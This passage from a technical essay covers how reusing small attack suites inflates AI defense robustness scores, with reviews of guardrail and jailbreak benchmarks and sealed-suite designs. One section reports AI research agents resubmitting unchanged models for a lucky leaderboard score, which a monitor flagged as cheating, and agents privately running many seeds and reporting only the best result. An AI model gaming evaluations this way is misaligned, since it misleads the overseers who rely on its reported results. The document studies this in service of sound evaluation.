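| 20 | 6.6 points | 2.0 points |
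| 100 | 8.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 3.4 points |

If the team tests the winner on eight fresh threats, the winner's expected score falls back to its true level. Adding more attacks from the original eight families wouldn't remove the gain.

Only the variation that differs between versions matters here. If hidden instructions are hard for every version, they lower all the scores alike and don't affect which version wins. Versions of one filter usually have a lot in common. If their results on a threat have a standard deviation of 10 points but a correlation of 0.91 with each other, the independent part has a standard deviation of only 3 points, and the best of 100 gains 2.7 points instead of 8.9. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives this kind of similarity as one reason reuse may do less harm in practice than the worst case allows. A search over very different designs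 has less of this protection.

The example also assumes that all the versions are equally good, so the winner's whole lead is luck. Suppose instead that their true levels differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, while results still vary by 10 points from threat to threat. The best of 100 would then score about 15 points above the average version, with around 10 of those points real and 5 due to luck. The team would still get a better defense by choosing with the suite than by picking at random, but it couldn't use the same suite to measure how much better.

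Step-by-step development can inflate a score through luck more than a single choice does. Suppose a team tries 100 small changes, one after another. Each randomly raises or lowers the result on each threat by about a point and, on average, makes no difference to future threats. If the team tested the changes separately and adopted only the best one, luck would raise its score by 0.9 points. If it keeps every change that raises the suite average, and the effects add up, the score rises by about 14 points. The defense then includes roughly fifty useless changes that each appeared to help when tested.

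Under the standard bound, a suite of eight threats can guarantee little. Scoring 100 fixed defenses to within 5 points at 95% confidence requires 1,659 independent threats. Even Liu and colleagues' large face-attack benchmark has only 54 attack methods, many of them related. With eight threats, the bound allows an error of 72 points for 100 defenses and 48 points for a single, untuned defense.

The 72-point margin is wide because Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how results are distributed, so it has to allow for very uneven ones. The actual errors may be much smaller. If the tester knew that the results followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin for 100 defenses on eight threats would shrink to about 12 points, and 49 threats would be enough to bring it down to 5. But few testers know the spread that well, and eight threats are too few to measure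 it accurately. All of these figures apply only to a fixed list. Once the team starts reacting to scores, it needs even more threats for the same guarantee.

### When AI agents run the search

AI agents can now design, test and revise methods without a person. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would make small open models safer. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour, receive its scores on three to five benchmarks, and start on the next idea.

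The agents never saw the test examples, but they did see the scores, along with a shared leaderboard and the code behind every entry. Selecting and copying winners, which might take a research field several years, therefore happened within a weekend. The copying seems to have helped. When the researchers removed the shared forum from a run on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users against the truth, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. (They ran each condition only once.)

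Chen and colleagues count their evaluations, recording 1,601 methods in all. When they compare the agents' best methods with human proposals, they note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and therefore "biased upwards". They also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods, so they call it a validation set. For the final test, they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns, and they selected nothing based on its results.

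Much of the improvement carried over to the hidden benchmark and to Petri. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for the final test beat it in almost every Petri comparison. The gains between the middle and the top of the leaderboard are more doubtful. For two failures, the researchers also ran Petri on methods from lower down the leaderboard. On Petri's scale, where lower is safer, methods for prompt injection scored 7.8 near the bottom, 5.6 at the tenth percentile, 2.5 near the middle and 2.1 at the top. For deception, the method near the middle scored 5.4 and the top method 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error.

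Selection by luck would produce this pattern, since the methods at the top of a leaderboard are both good and lucky. But Chen and colleagues point out that the small models may have had little room left to improve, or that the gains may continue too slowly for the test to detect. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Some agents deliberately resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky rerun reached the top three of its leaderboard, but none of the flagged attempts is among the methods the paper reports as its best.

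In another experiment, three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks. Each team saw its score on only one benchmark, so it was tuning against a single threat if each benchmark counts as one. Together the teams trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the benchmark. But when the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it had never seen, the average change from the untrained model was close to zero.

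Agents don't always overfit, though. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude-based agents develop models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw only their validation scores, and the researchers kept a third set of data out of the search. On all eight datasets, scores on the validation data stayed close to scores on the unused data.

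The researchers then gave agents the validation examples themselves, told them to maximize the score at all costs, and in several tasks made overfitting easier with smaller validation sets or wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data. Many of these agents had trained on the validation examples, so the gap was partly due to training contamination and is weaker evidence of how much agents can overfit from scores alone.

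Bertran and colleagues attribute the good behavior in the first experiment to the fact that successful strategies can be described briefly. They compressed each agent's strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens, gave it to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data, and asked that agent to rebuild the model. The new agent matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A note that short can include an architecture and a few settings, but has little room for the quirks of thousands of test items. In terms of the tree, the agents could have taken a huge number of branches but kept to a small group of familiar ones.

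That is a good reason to expect less damage than the worst case, and it may well apply to people too. It is less reassuring for a suite of eight threats, because the validation sets in these experiments had at least 5,000 items, drawn from the same source as the unused data. With only eight threats, even a short note can capture quirks of the suite. "Decode base64 and block role-play" is only a few words long, but it could add many points on one suite and very few on the next.

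Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, build the separation into the agent system. Their agents, which enter machine-learning competitions, train on 80% of the labeled data. Another 10% provides the scores that guide the search, and the last 10% is used to choose the final entry. They cite earlier experiments in which choosing the entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that increase is probably luck, since choosing by test score favors entries that happened to do well on the test.

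The paper concludes that the overfitting reported in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorizing the data. This is only partly reassuring for a tester, because the highest-scoring of 100 equally good defenses in the eight-threat example hasn't memorized anything either, and its score is still 8.9 points too high.

Correcting for selection requires knowing how many versions the search tried, which can be hard to find out when agents do the work. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) recommends counting every attempt that the evaluator scored, across all generations of a search, and mentions agents that privately run a method with many random seeds and share only the best result. *FML-bench* (2026) reports a different figure, the improvement on validation data minus the improvement on test data, which directly estimates how far an agent has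 overfitted as long as the two sets are equally hard. A log of leaderboard entries can't replace either figure, because an agent that runs thirty seeds on the held-out suite and posts one result appears in the log as a single query.

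## Evidence on whether reuse has inflated robustness scores

The best evidence on how much reuse inflates scores in practice comes from ordinary image classification. By 2019, researchers had tuned models on the same few test sets for almost ten years. Most of the apparent progress was real, despite the common belief that much of it might not be. The effect of reuse is much less clear for attacks and defenses, because nobody seems to have run an equally careful study.

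### New images for old tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They took new pictures from the original sources and repeated the original labeling as closely as they could. Two graduate students labeled the new CIFAR-10 images, as students had done for the original set, and paid online workers again checked the ImageNet photographs. The new sets had 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 ImageNet images. The researchers then used both the old and new sets to test models from a decade of research.

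Every model did worse on the new images:

| Benchmark | Model | Old test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best on the old test | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best on the old test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

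If tuning to the old tests had caused these drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Instead, the best recent models lost less than the old ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the two tests roughly followed

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-72.7,$$

so each point that researchers gained on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11. Heavy overfitting would have pushed the slope below 1, since later gains would have carried over less and less. The ranking of the models also barely changed.

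Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's two error rates into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

*S* is the old test set and *D* is the population its images came from. *S′* and *D′* are the new test set and its population. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning makes the old error rate look too low. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which is nonzero if the new images are systematically harder or easier than the old ones. The last bracket is the sampling error in the new set, which is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images.

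The distribution gap was very sensitive to small choices in how the photographs were selected. The researchers made three versions of the new ImageNet test from one pool of photographs, all with correct labels. The versions differed in how many of the online workers had agreed that a photograph showed its category. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version whose level of agreement was closest to the old test's, 3.2 points lower on a version with more agreement, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most. A later reanalysis found statistical biases in how the new set was assembled. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), correcting for them reduced the drop to about 3.6%.

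Despite these results, reuse could still have raised every model's score on the old test by about the same amount. Newer models would still have looked better on both tests, and the slope would not have shown the inflation. Ruling this out requires two test sets from a single random split, so that neither is harder than the other.

### 120 competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has for years split its test sets into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole test set but see only their score on the public part during the competition. The score on the private part is revealed at the end and decides the winner. If the split is random, any systematically higher scores on the public part must come from contestants reacting to the scores they saw.

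Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores on the public and private parts of the test set in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 were scored by accuracy, the largest with 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 test examples in each part. In nearly all 34, submissions that did better on the public part did correspondingly better on the private part. Among the top 10% of submissions, where luck should matter most, the two scores differed by about one point or less in the four most popular accuracy competitions.

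Reuse probably had some effect. Statistically significant gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, and least common among each team's first submission, as one would expect if contestants were gradually fitting the public part. However, the test assumes that submissions are independent, which they aren't. With hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable, and these gaps were too small to change which submissions counted as good.

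Five accuracy competitions had larger gaps. One hadn't split its data randomly. Three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count any of these as clear cases of overfitting through reuse, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that people will reuse.

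### Models that make the same mistakes

The effect is small partly because the models resemble each other. They tend to get the same test items right by chance, so choosing between them does little to inflate the score.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this for 66 ImageNet models. If two models have error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and make their mistakes independently, the share of images on which they are both right or both wrong is

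$$(1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)+\mu_1\mu_2.$$

If two models with the average accuracy of 75.6% made errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 63% of the images. Across all pairs of models, independence would have given an average of 62%, but the actual average was 85%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

The researchers then calculated how many models a tester could score on ImageNet's 50,000 images while keeping every score within one percentage point of its true value, with 95% confidence. If the models are chosen in advance, the standard method guarantees this for up to 257,397 of them. Allowing for 85% similarity between models raises the number about fourfold. A stronger assumption, that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, raises it to about 100 million.

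The tree of versions that a developer might build in response to scores can pass even 100 million after 27 rounds, so similarity can explain only part of ImageNet's durability. Mania and colleagues expect that several explanations work together. They also leave open whether models for other tasks are as similar as image classifiers.

### From test images to attack families

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a benchmark score is a sound estimate of performance on new data when the test data are independent of the models, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough items. ImageNet research violated the first condition for years without much harm, but it used 50,000 test images, and nobody had chosen them for their ability to fool classifiers.

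An attack suite usually has only a handful of families, which researchers didn't choose at random. Such suites resemble the Kaggle competition with data from seven people more than they resemble ImageNet. Like many attack suites, that competition had thousands of test items but very few independent sources. A suite with 8,000 attacks from eight families has 8,000 of the suggested 10,000 examples if each attack counts as one, but only eight if each family does.

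Defenses may also resemble each other less than image classifiers do. In the iris rotation by Boyd and colleagues, two detectors' miss rates on the withheld printouts differed so much that the detectors could have agreed on at most about 35% of them. This was partly because one detector flagged nearly everything.

Some direct evidence on robustness is reassuring. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defenses against small pixel changes, tested defenses on CIFAR-10 and several variants, including Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set. Defenses with higher robust accuracy on the original images tended to have higher robust accuracy on the variants too, so the advantages gained over years of work on the same images carried over to other images. But because *RobustBench* kept the attack and the limit on pixel changes the same, this is evidence only about reusing images. Defenses tuned to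 that attack could have shown the same correlation.

### Why a new suite can give a lower score

When a defense does well on an old suite and badly on a new one, reuse is only one of the possible causes:

| Cause | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training contamination | The defense trained on the old suite's attacks or close copies | Retrain it without them and score it again |
| Reuse contamination | Scores on the old suite influenced the design | Compare it with defenses from before the old suite existed |
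| Harder or different attacks | The new suite is more difficult or tests another skill | Score defenses whose designers had seen neither suite |
| Tailored attacks | Somebody designed the new attacks to beat this defense | Score it on attacks designed without knowledge of it |

Several of these can happen at once. Contamination of either kind means the old score was too high even for the threats the old suite was supposed to represent. If the new attacks are simply harder, the old score may have been accurate for those threats, and the mistake was to assume it applied more widely.

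For prompt injection, the new attacks do seem to be harder. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) collected attacks from a public competition to hijack an email assistant and replayed them on models that hadn't been part of the competition. The attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, compared with less than 5% on earlier benchmarks. GPT-4o's attack success rate also rose, from 20% on AgentDojo, one of those benchmarks, to 58%. Contestants had been free to keep improving their attacks, so a higher success rate is unsurprising even for a model that nobody had tuned to the older tests. SecAlign's increase therefore isn't clear evidence of overfitting to the earlier benchmarks.

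Tailored attacks can produce even larger drops. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, reports that attacks adapted to each of twelve published defenses broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses. These results don't isolate the effect of reuse, because the attacks changed too, and the study had no comparison group of untuned defenses to show how much of the drop came from that change alone. A defense whose designers had consulted the original test only once could have done just as badly.

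### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) is the study that comes closest to showing inflated scores for language-model defenses. It tested ten guardrails, which are separate models that screen prompts for harmful requests, on public prompts and on 145 new prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but was only 33.8% accurate on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points.

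Young suggests that guardrails like Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on them, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. Part of the drop in accuracy on the new prompts occurred because only 7% of them were harmless, compared with about 38% of the public ones. A guardrail that rarely blocks anything is right about nearly all harmless prompts and wrong about most harmful ones, so its accuracy falls when a smaller share of the prompts is harmless.

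The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If a guardrail's accuracy is $a_0$ on harmless prompts and $a_1$ on harmful ones, and neither changes between the two sets, then

$$\text{expected drop}=(0.385-0.069)\,(a_0-a_1).$$

Applying this to the accuracies that Young reports for the whole test gives the last column:

| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop (points) | Drop expected from the mix alone |
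|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop but hardly any of Qwen3Guard's. Qwen3Guard got 49 of the 145 new prompts right, and 135 of the 145 were harmful. Even if all 49 were harmful, it caught only 36% of the harmful prompts.

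The mix also makes the size of the drop a poor way to rank guardrails, although Young recommends using it for that. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would score about 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one, so it would appear to generalize better than any real guardrail. The two guardrails with the smallest drops, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, each misclassified more than a third of the harmless prompts.

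The new prompts also differ in style. Many of the public prompts are open requests for something harmful, such as a phishing email, while the new ones are framed as research, business or customer service. Young notes that this choice may favor styles that seemed likely to succeed. Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and judging by the category counts, a guardrail was supposed to block it. In another, a customer requests a late refund because a grandmother has died. A guardrail that allows these prompts may just be built on a different definition of harm.

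The type of prompt apparently affected difficulty more than how long it had been public, at least on average. Averaged over the guardrails, the error rate was 56.9% on jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023, but between 8.9% and 27.8% on the plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark from 2024. The older jailbreaks had been available to developers for longer, so training contamination should have made them easier.

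However, the guardrails' ranking changed far more than the image classifiers' did. Across the nine guardrails with published results for both sets, the rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Harder prompts of the same kind would probably have lowered the scores without changing the order so much. Tuning to public prompts could have changed the order, but so could different policies about what to block or the change in the mix of prompts.

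The paper also miscounts its prompts. It reports 1,445, but the sources in its dataset table add up to 1,545, because the harmless prompts sum to 610 instead of the stated 510. The comparison of public and new prompts also omits one of the ten guardrails. If the extra 100 harmless prompts belong in the public set, the mix alone would predict a 27.1-point drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B, slightly more than the actual drop, but would leave most of Qwen3Guard's drop unexplained.

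Attributing that drop to reuse would require knowing how Alibaba developed the model, including which public benchmarks it consulted and how often, and the study has no information about this. Testing the model on 145 more prompts in the old public style that had never appeared online would also help. If Qwen3Guard blocked those as reliably as the public ones, the new prompts' style probably caused the drop.

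### From 1.000 to 0.000

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, built a small detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections and compared it with existing ones, including protectai-v2, a widely used prompt-injection detector. The F1 of protectai-v2 fell from 1.000 on their own test of 50 prompts to 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They describe this drop as evidence of memorization.

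A language model wrote the 50 prompts, which include harmless requests, jailbreaks and injections. The researchers warn that this model may have reproduced publicly known attacks, so protectai-v2 could have been trained on similar ones. But such overlap would explain only the high score.

The low score comes from a different task. The JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful. One that Young quotes asks for a defamatory article about a US president. The request isn't hidden in an email or encoded, and it doesn't tell the model to ignore its instructions. A detector of injected instructions should arguably let it through, because the request contains no injected instructions. Protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

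The figure of 0.000 also can't be what the paper's table calls it, the highest F1 at any threshold. A detector that flags all 200 prompts catches every harmful one, and half of its alarms are correct, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2\times 0.5\times 1}{0.5+1}\approx 0.667.$$

Some threshold always flags every prompt, so the true maximum F1 is at least 0.667. The reported score must therefore come from a fixed threshold. protectai-v2's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.600 on the same prompts, which is poor but better than guessing. GuardNet's own F1 of 0.714 is less impressive because flagging everything would score nearly as well.

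The development of GuardNet itself is a clearer example of reuse. Neves and colleagues used the same 50 prompts to compare versions and to choose the alarm threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 raised the F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. They point out that tuning on a final test set makes the result look too good. Testing on another 50 prompts from the same generator would show how much of the improvement is real. Testing on JailbreakBench can't show this because it also changes the task.

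### Two suites, two generations of defenses

A study could isolate the effect of reuse by combining the best features of the image studies. The researchers would collect a pool of attack families, randomly assign half to suite A and half to suite B, then publish A and keep B private. A few years later, they would use both suites to score defenses finished before A was published and defenses finished afterwards. Recht and colleagues wanted to use such a split for their image benchmarks but knew of none.

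Suppose the average robust accuracy turned out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Defenses | Suite A | Suite B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before A's release | 46% | 40% | 6 |
| From after A's release | 71% | 56% | 15 |

Nobody could have tuned the older defenses to A, so their gap of 6 points means that A's attacks happen to be easier. For the newer defenses the gap is 15 points. The estimated inflation is the difference between the gaps:

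$$(71-56)-(46-40)=9\text{ points}.$$

Defenses improved by 25 points on suite A and by 16 on suite B. Most of the progress was therefore real, but 9 of the 25 points were specific to A.

Those 9 points could come from training contamination, because the newer defenses might have trained on A's attacks. The researchers could test this by retraining the newer defenses from clean starting weights, without A's attacks or close copies, while keeping the designs and settings the same. Suppose the retrained copies score 67% on A and 55% on B, a gap of 12 points, which is 6 more than for the older defenses. Training contamination then accounts for about 3 of the 9 points and the designs for the other 6. Those 6 may not all come from repeated scoring, because a designer can also read about A's attacks and prepare for them without running any queries.

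The margin of error depends on the number of families. Suppose each suite has eight, and the improvement from older to newer defenses varies between families with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% interval for the inflation is then

$$9\pm 2.145\times 10\times\sqrt{\tfrac18+\tfrac18}\approx 9\pm 10.7,$$

so the study couldn't rule out that there was no inflation at all. It would take about 32 families in each suite to reduce the margin to 5 points.

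Subtracting the gaps also assumes that, without reuse, A would be easier than B by the same amount for weak and strong defenses. On the CIFAR-10 line, though, an image model that scores 85% on the old test loses about 14 points on the new one, while one that scores 95% loses about 7. If the gap also shrank as defenses improved, the subtraction would hide some of the inflation. With enough older defenses, the researchers could instead fit a line to those defenses' scores on the two suites and check whether newer defenses score higher on A than the line predicts from their scores on B.

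If suite A is already public, someone would have to build B afterwards, using the same procedure and only attacks that existed when A came out. This is less reliable because newer defenses may have trained on those attacks too, which would raise their scores on B and make the inflation look smaller.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for attacks. The jailbreak experiment by Chen and colleagues has two of the things the comparison needs, a baseline from the untrained model and a log of every attempt. But the three benchmarks that each team of agents never saw were different tests, not the second half of a random split, so the lack of improvement on them could reflect either fitting one benchmark's quirks or learning a skill that the others don't test. A proper split with 32 families in each suite would need 64 families, more than the 54 attack methods in Liu and colleagues'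 face-attack benchmark.

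## Keeping a suite sealed and limiting what it reveals

The two-suite comparison would need a custodian to hold suite B for years and keep using it without revealing the attacks. A suite kept this way is called a sealed suite, a held-out suite that the defenses' developers never see. Developers submit a defense, or the custodian picks one, and the custodian runs the test and returns a score.

Keeping the attacks secret prevents most training contamination and stops designers from studying the attacks and preparing for them. But it does little to prevent reuse contamination, since a developer could run the coin-flip vote without seeing an attack. The custodian therefore has to limit the scores it releases as well as keep the attacks secret.

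### A sealed jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Benchmark in October 2026. MLCommons holds the attacks and chooses which systems to test, so developers can't submit one version after another. Maple and colleagues ranked open-weight chat models, whose weights anyone can download, by downloads over the previous month. They took the most popular ones, with at most one per company in each of two size classes, and gave the developers 14 days' notice. They lost two of the ten models when the hosting service changed its catalog, which left three models with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones.

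Testing only open-weight models protects the prompts. A closed model usually runs on servers its developer controls, so testing one means sending the developer every attack. However, this restriction excludes many of the most widely used systems from the benchmark. MLCommons plans to add them later.

The test starts from 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime and privacy violations. Each system receives the requests in plain form and again after jailbreaks have rewritten them, and a group of language models judges the replies. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. (The plain figure isn't an estimate of everyday behavior, because the researchers picked requests that most of twelve trial systems had handled safely.)

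That 7.57-point rise is an average over very different systems. The three smaller models got worse by about 21 points, so the five larger ones barely changed as a group. Three of the larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. Violent crime had the largest increase of any hazard, from 1.56% (3 replies out of 192) to 16.67%.

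MLCommons publishes some of what lies behind these numbers and withholds the rest:

| | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results | A grade and the change under attack for each system; averages for each hazard and attack category | Each system's results by hazard or attack category |
| Attacks | The taxonomy and the rules for choosing attacks | Which attacks it used, the rewritten prompts, the code |
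| Judge | The scoring rubric, the steps and the error rates | The models, their prompts and their thresholds |

Maple and colleagues withhold the attacks because other people could use them and because developers could tune their systems to them. They also withhold the judge's details, because developers could tune to the judge instead of making their systems safer. MLCommons does not report each system's results by hazard because the judge makes too many errors for those results to have reliable margins of error.

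MLCommons keeps the full record, including prompts, replies and human labels, for authorized auditors and researchers. So far, one member organization has reviewed the attack implementations.

Keeping the attacks secret doesn't make them new. MLCommons takes all its jailbreaks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. A developer who reads the same literature already knows the techniques, but not which dozen MLCommons picked. This uncertainty is useful because she has to prepare for all of them, but the score still measures resistance to known techniques in unfamiliar wording. Maple and colleagues consider whether the systems with the three odd results recognize a jailbreak's format and refuse whatever is inside it. The systems may also have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have misread the replies.

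### Practice prompts and test prompts

The plain requests come from the public half of AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark for chatbots, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, introduced with separate practice and hidden prompts. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four ways to run it:

| Test | Prompts | Judge | May developers publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
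| Demo | 1,200 public prompts | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 practice prompts | MLCommons' private judge | No |
| Official | 12,000 secret prompts | MLCommons' private judge | Yes |

Developers can use the practice prompts as often as they like and save the secret ones for the end. MLCommons expects practice and official scores to be similar in most cases. If a system scores much higher on the practice prompts, one likely cause is that it was tuned to them, as can happen with the public part of a Kaggle test set.

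The arrangement has some leaks. The online practice test uses the official test's private judge on prompts the developer knows, so over many runs she can learn what kinds of reply get past it, which would improve her official grade. MLCommons also describes the demo prompts as a 10% random sample of the official test. If that is literally true, a tenth of the secret prompts are public, but MLCommons may have meant a sample of the practice set.

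A bigger leak is that the official test sends its 12,000 secret prompts to each system through a hosting service or the developer's own interface, so whoever runs that server receives them all. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college-admissions exam. Test-takers forget most of the questions, but a model provider can log every prompt and train on it later. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing hidden prompts regularly and limiting how often any system receives them.

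### How much a score gives away

MLCommons treats any change that affects how a system works from end to end as creating a different system (*What is the AILuminate benchmark?*). This is sound, because a patched model may behave differently, but a team that patches its model every month then needs a new score every month, and each score requires another query to the suite.

The simplest limit is a cap on queries, but the detail in each answer also matters. Suppose a developer may submit ten versions, and the custodian wants the suite to be accurate to within 5 percentage points for every version she might build, with 95% confidence. If she learns only whether each version passed, the suite needs 2,124 independent attacks by Hoeffding's bound. If she receives a whole-number percentage, each submission has 101 possible answers, and the suite needs about 9,050. These are worst-case figures,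 but they show why a custodian might prefer to return a grade rather than a percentage.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that changes a developer's score only when she beats her previous best by a set margin. They state the rule for error rates. For robust accuracy, where higher is better, it is

$$R_t=\begin{cases}[h_t]_\eta & \text{if } h_t>R_{t-1}+\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

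Here $h_t$ is the score of submission *t* on the sealed suite, $R_t$ is the score that the developer sees, η is the margin, and the brackets mean rounding to the nearest multiple of η. The first submission always gets a score. With a margin of 5 points, four invented submissions would go like this:

| Submission | Actual score on the suite | Must exceed | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.8% | – | 60% |
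| 2 | 64.2% | 65% | 60% |
| 3 | 66.4% | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 70% | 65% |

Submission 2 was a small improvement and submission 4 did much worse, but the developer sees an unchanged score both times. She can't use the suite to collect dozens of tiny gains, some real and some due to chance, but she may also discard a change that helped.

With this margin, the score can rise only about 20 times, however many versions she submits. A list of the submissions that raised it, with the new scores, would record everything she learned from the leaderboard. By Blum and Hardt's count, 10,000 submissions could produce no more distinct histories than about 431 yes-or-no answers could. An ordinary leaderboard that showed only whether each submission improved would give 10,000 such answers. As a result, the Ladder's worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its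 square root.

Limiting feedback in this way seems to do little harm to honest competitors. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and only a few of the top ten changed places. They also suggest that the Ladder may help explain why reused test sets have often stayed so reliable. Researchers who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best already follow a similar rule.

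Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, found ways around the Ladder. A developer can game the version that sets its own margin by changing two answers at a time, because it accepts very small gains when successive submissions are nearly identical. Using a new account for every submission works against the fixed-margin version too, since each account gets a fresh score and the Ladder then protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard. Custodians should therefore count queries by organization, including all its subsidiaries and AI agents. Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter variant that attaches a Ladder to each rank on the leaderboard, so extra accounts don't help.

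The small size of a sealed attack suite is a harder problem. By Zheng's rule of thumb, a margin of 10 points needs about 1,000 test items and a margin of 1 point needs about a million, because the margin shrinks as the cube root of the sample size grows. For claims about new threats, each family counts as one item. Eight families would support a margin of around 50 points, so the suite could give almost no feedback.

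### Pass or fail

The custodian can also set a bar in advance and reveal only whether a defense cleared it. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, proposed this for scientists who explore one part of their data and confirm their hypotheses on another. If each test has at most a probability *p* of passing a false claim, then the chance of any false pass is at most

$$s^k p,$$

where *s* is the number of submissions and *k* is the number of passes after which the custodian closes the suite. With 20 submissions, one pass allowed and *p* at 0.1%, the chance is at most 2%. Allowing a second pass raises the limit to 40%, so the custodian should normally retire the suite after the first.

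A small suite needs a high passing score to keep *p* that low. Suppose a defense's results across threats follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the suite has eight threats drawn at random. To support a claim of 60% average robust accuracy against new threats, the custodian would have to set the passing score at about 71%. Many good defenses would fail, but the developer would learn very little from failing, and the method doesn't require her own test data to agree with the sealed attacks.

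### Why Thresholdout is a poor fit

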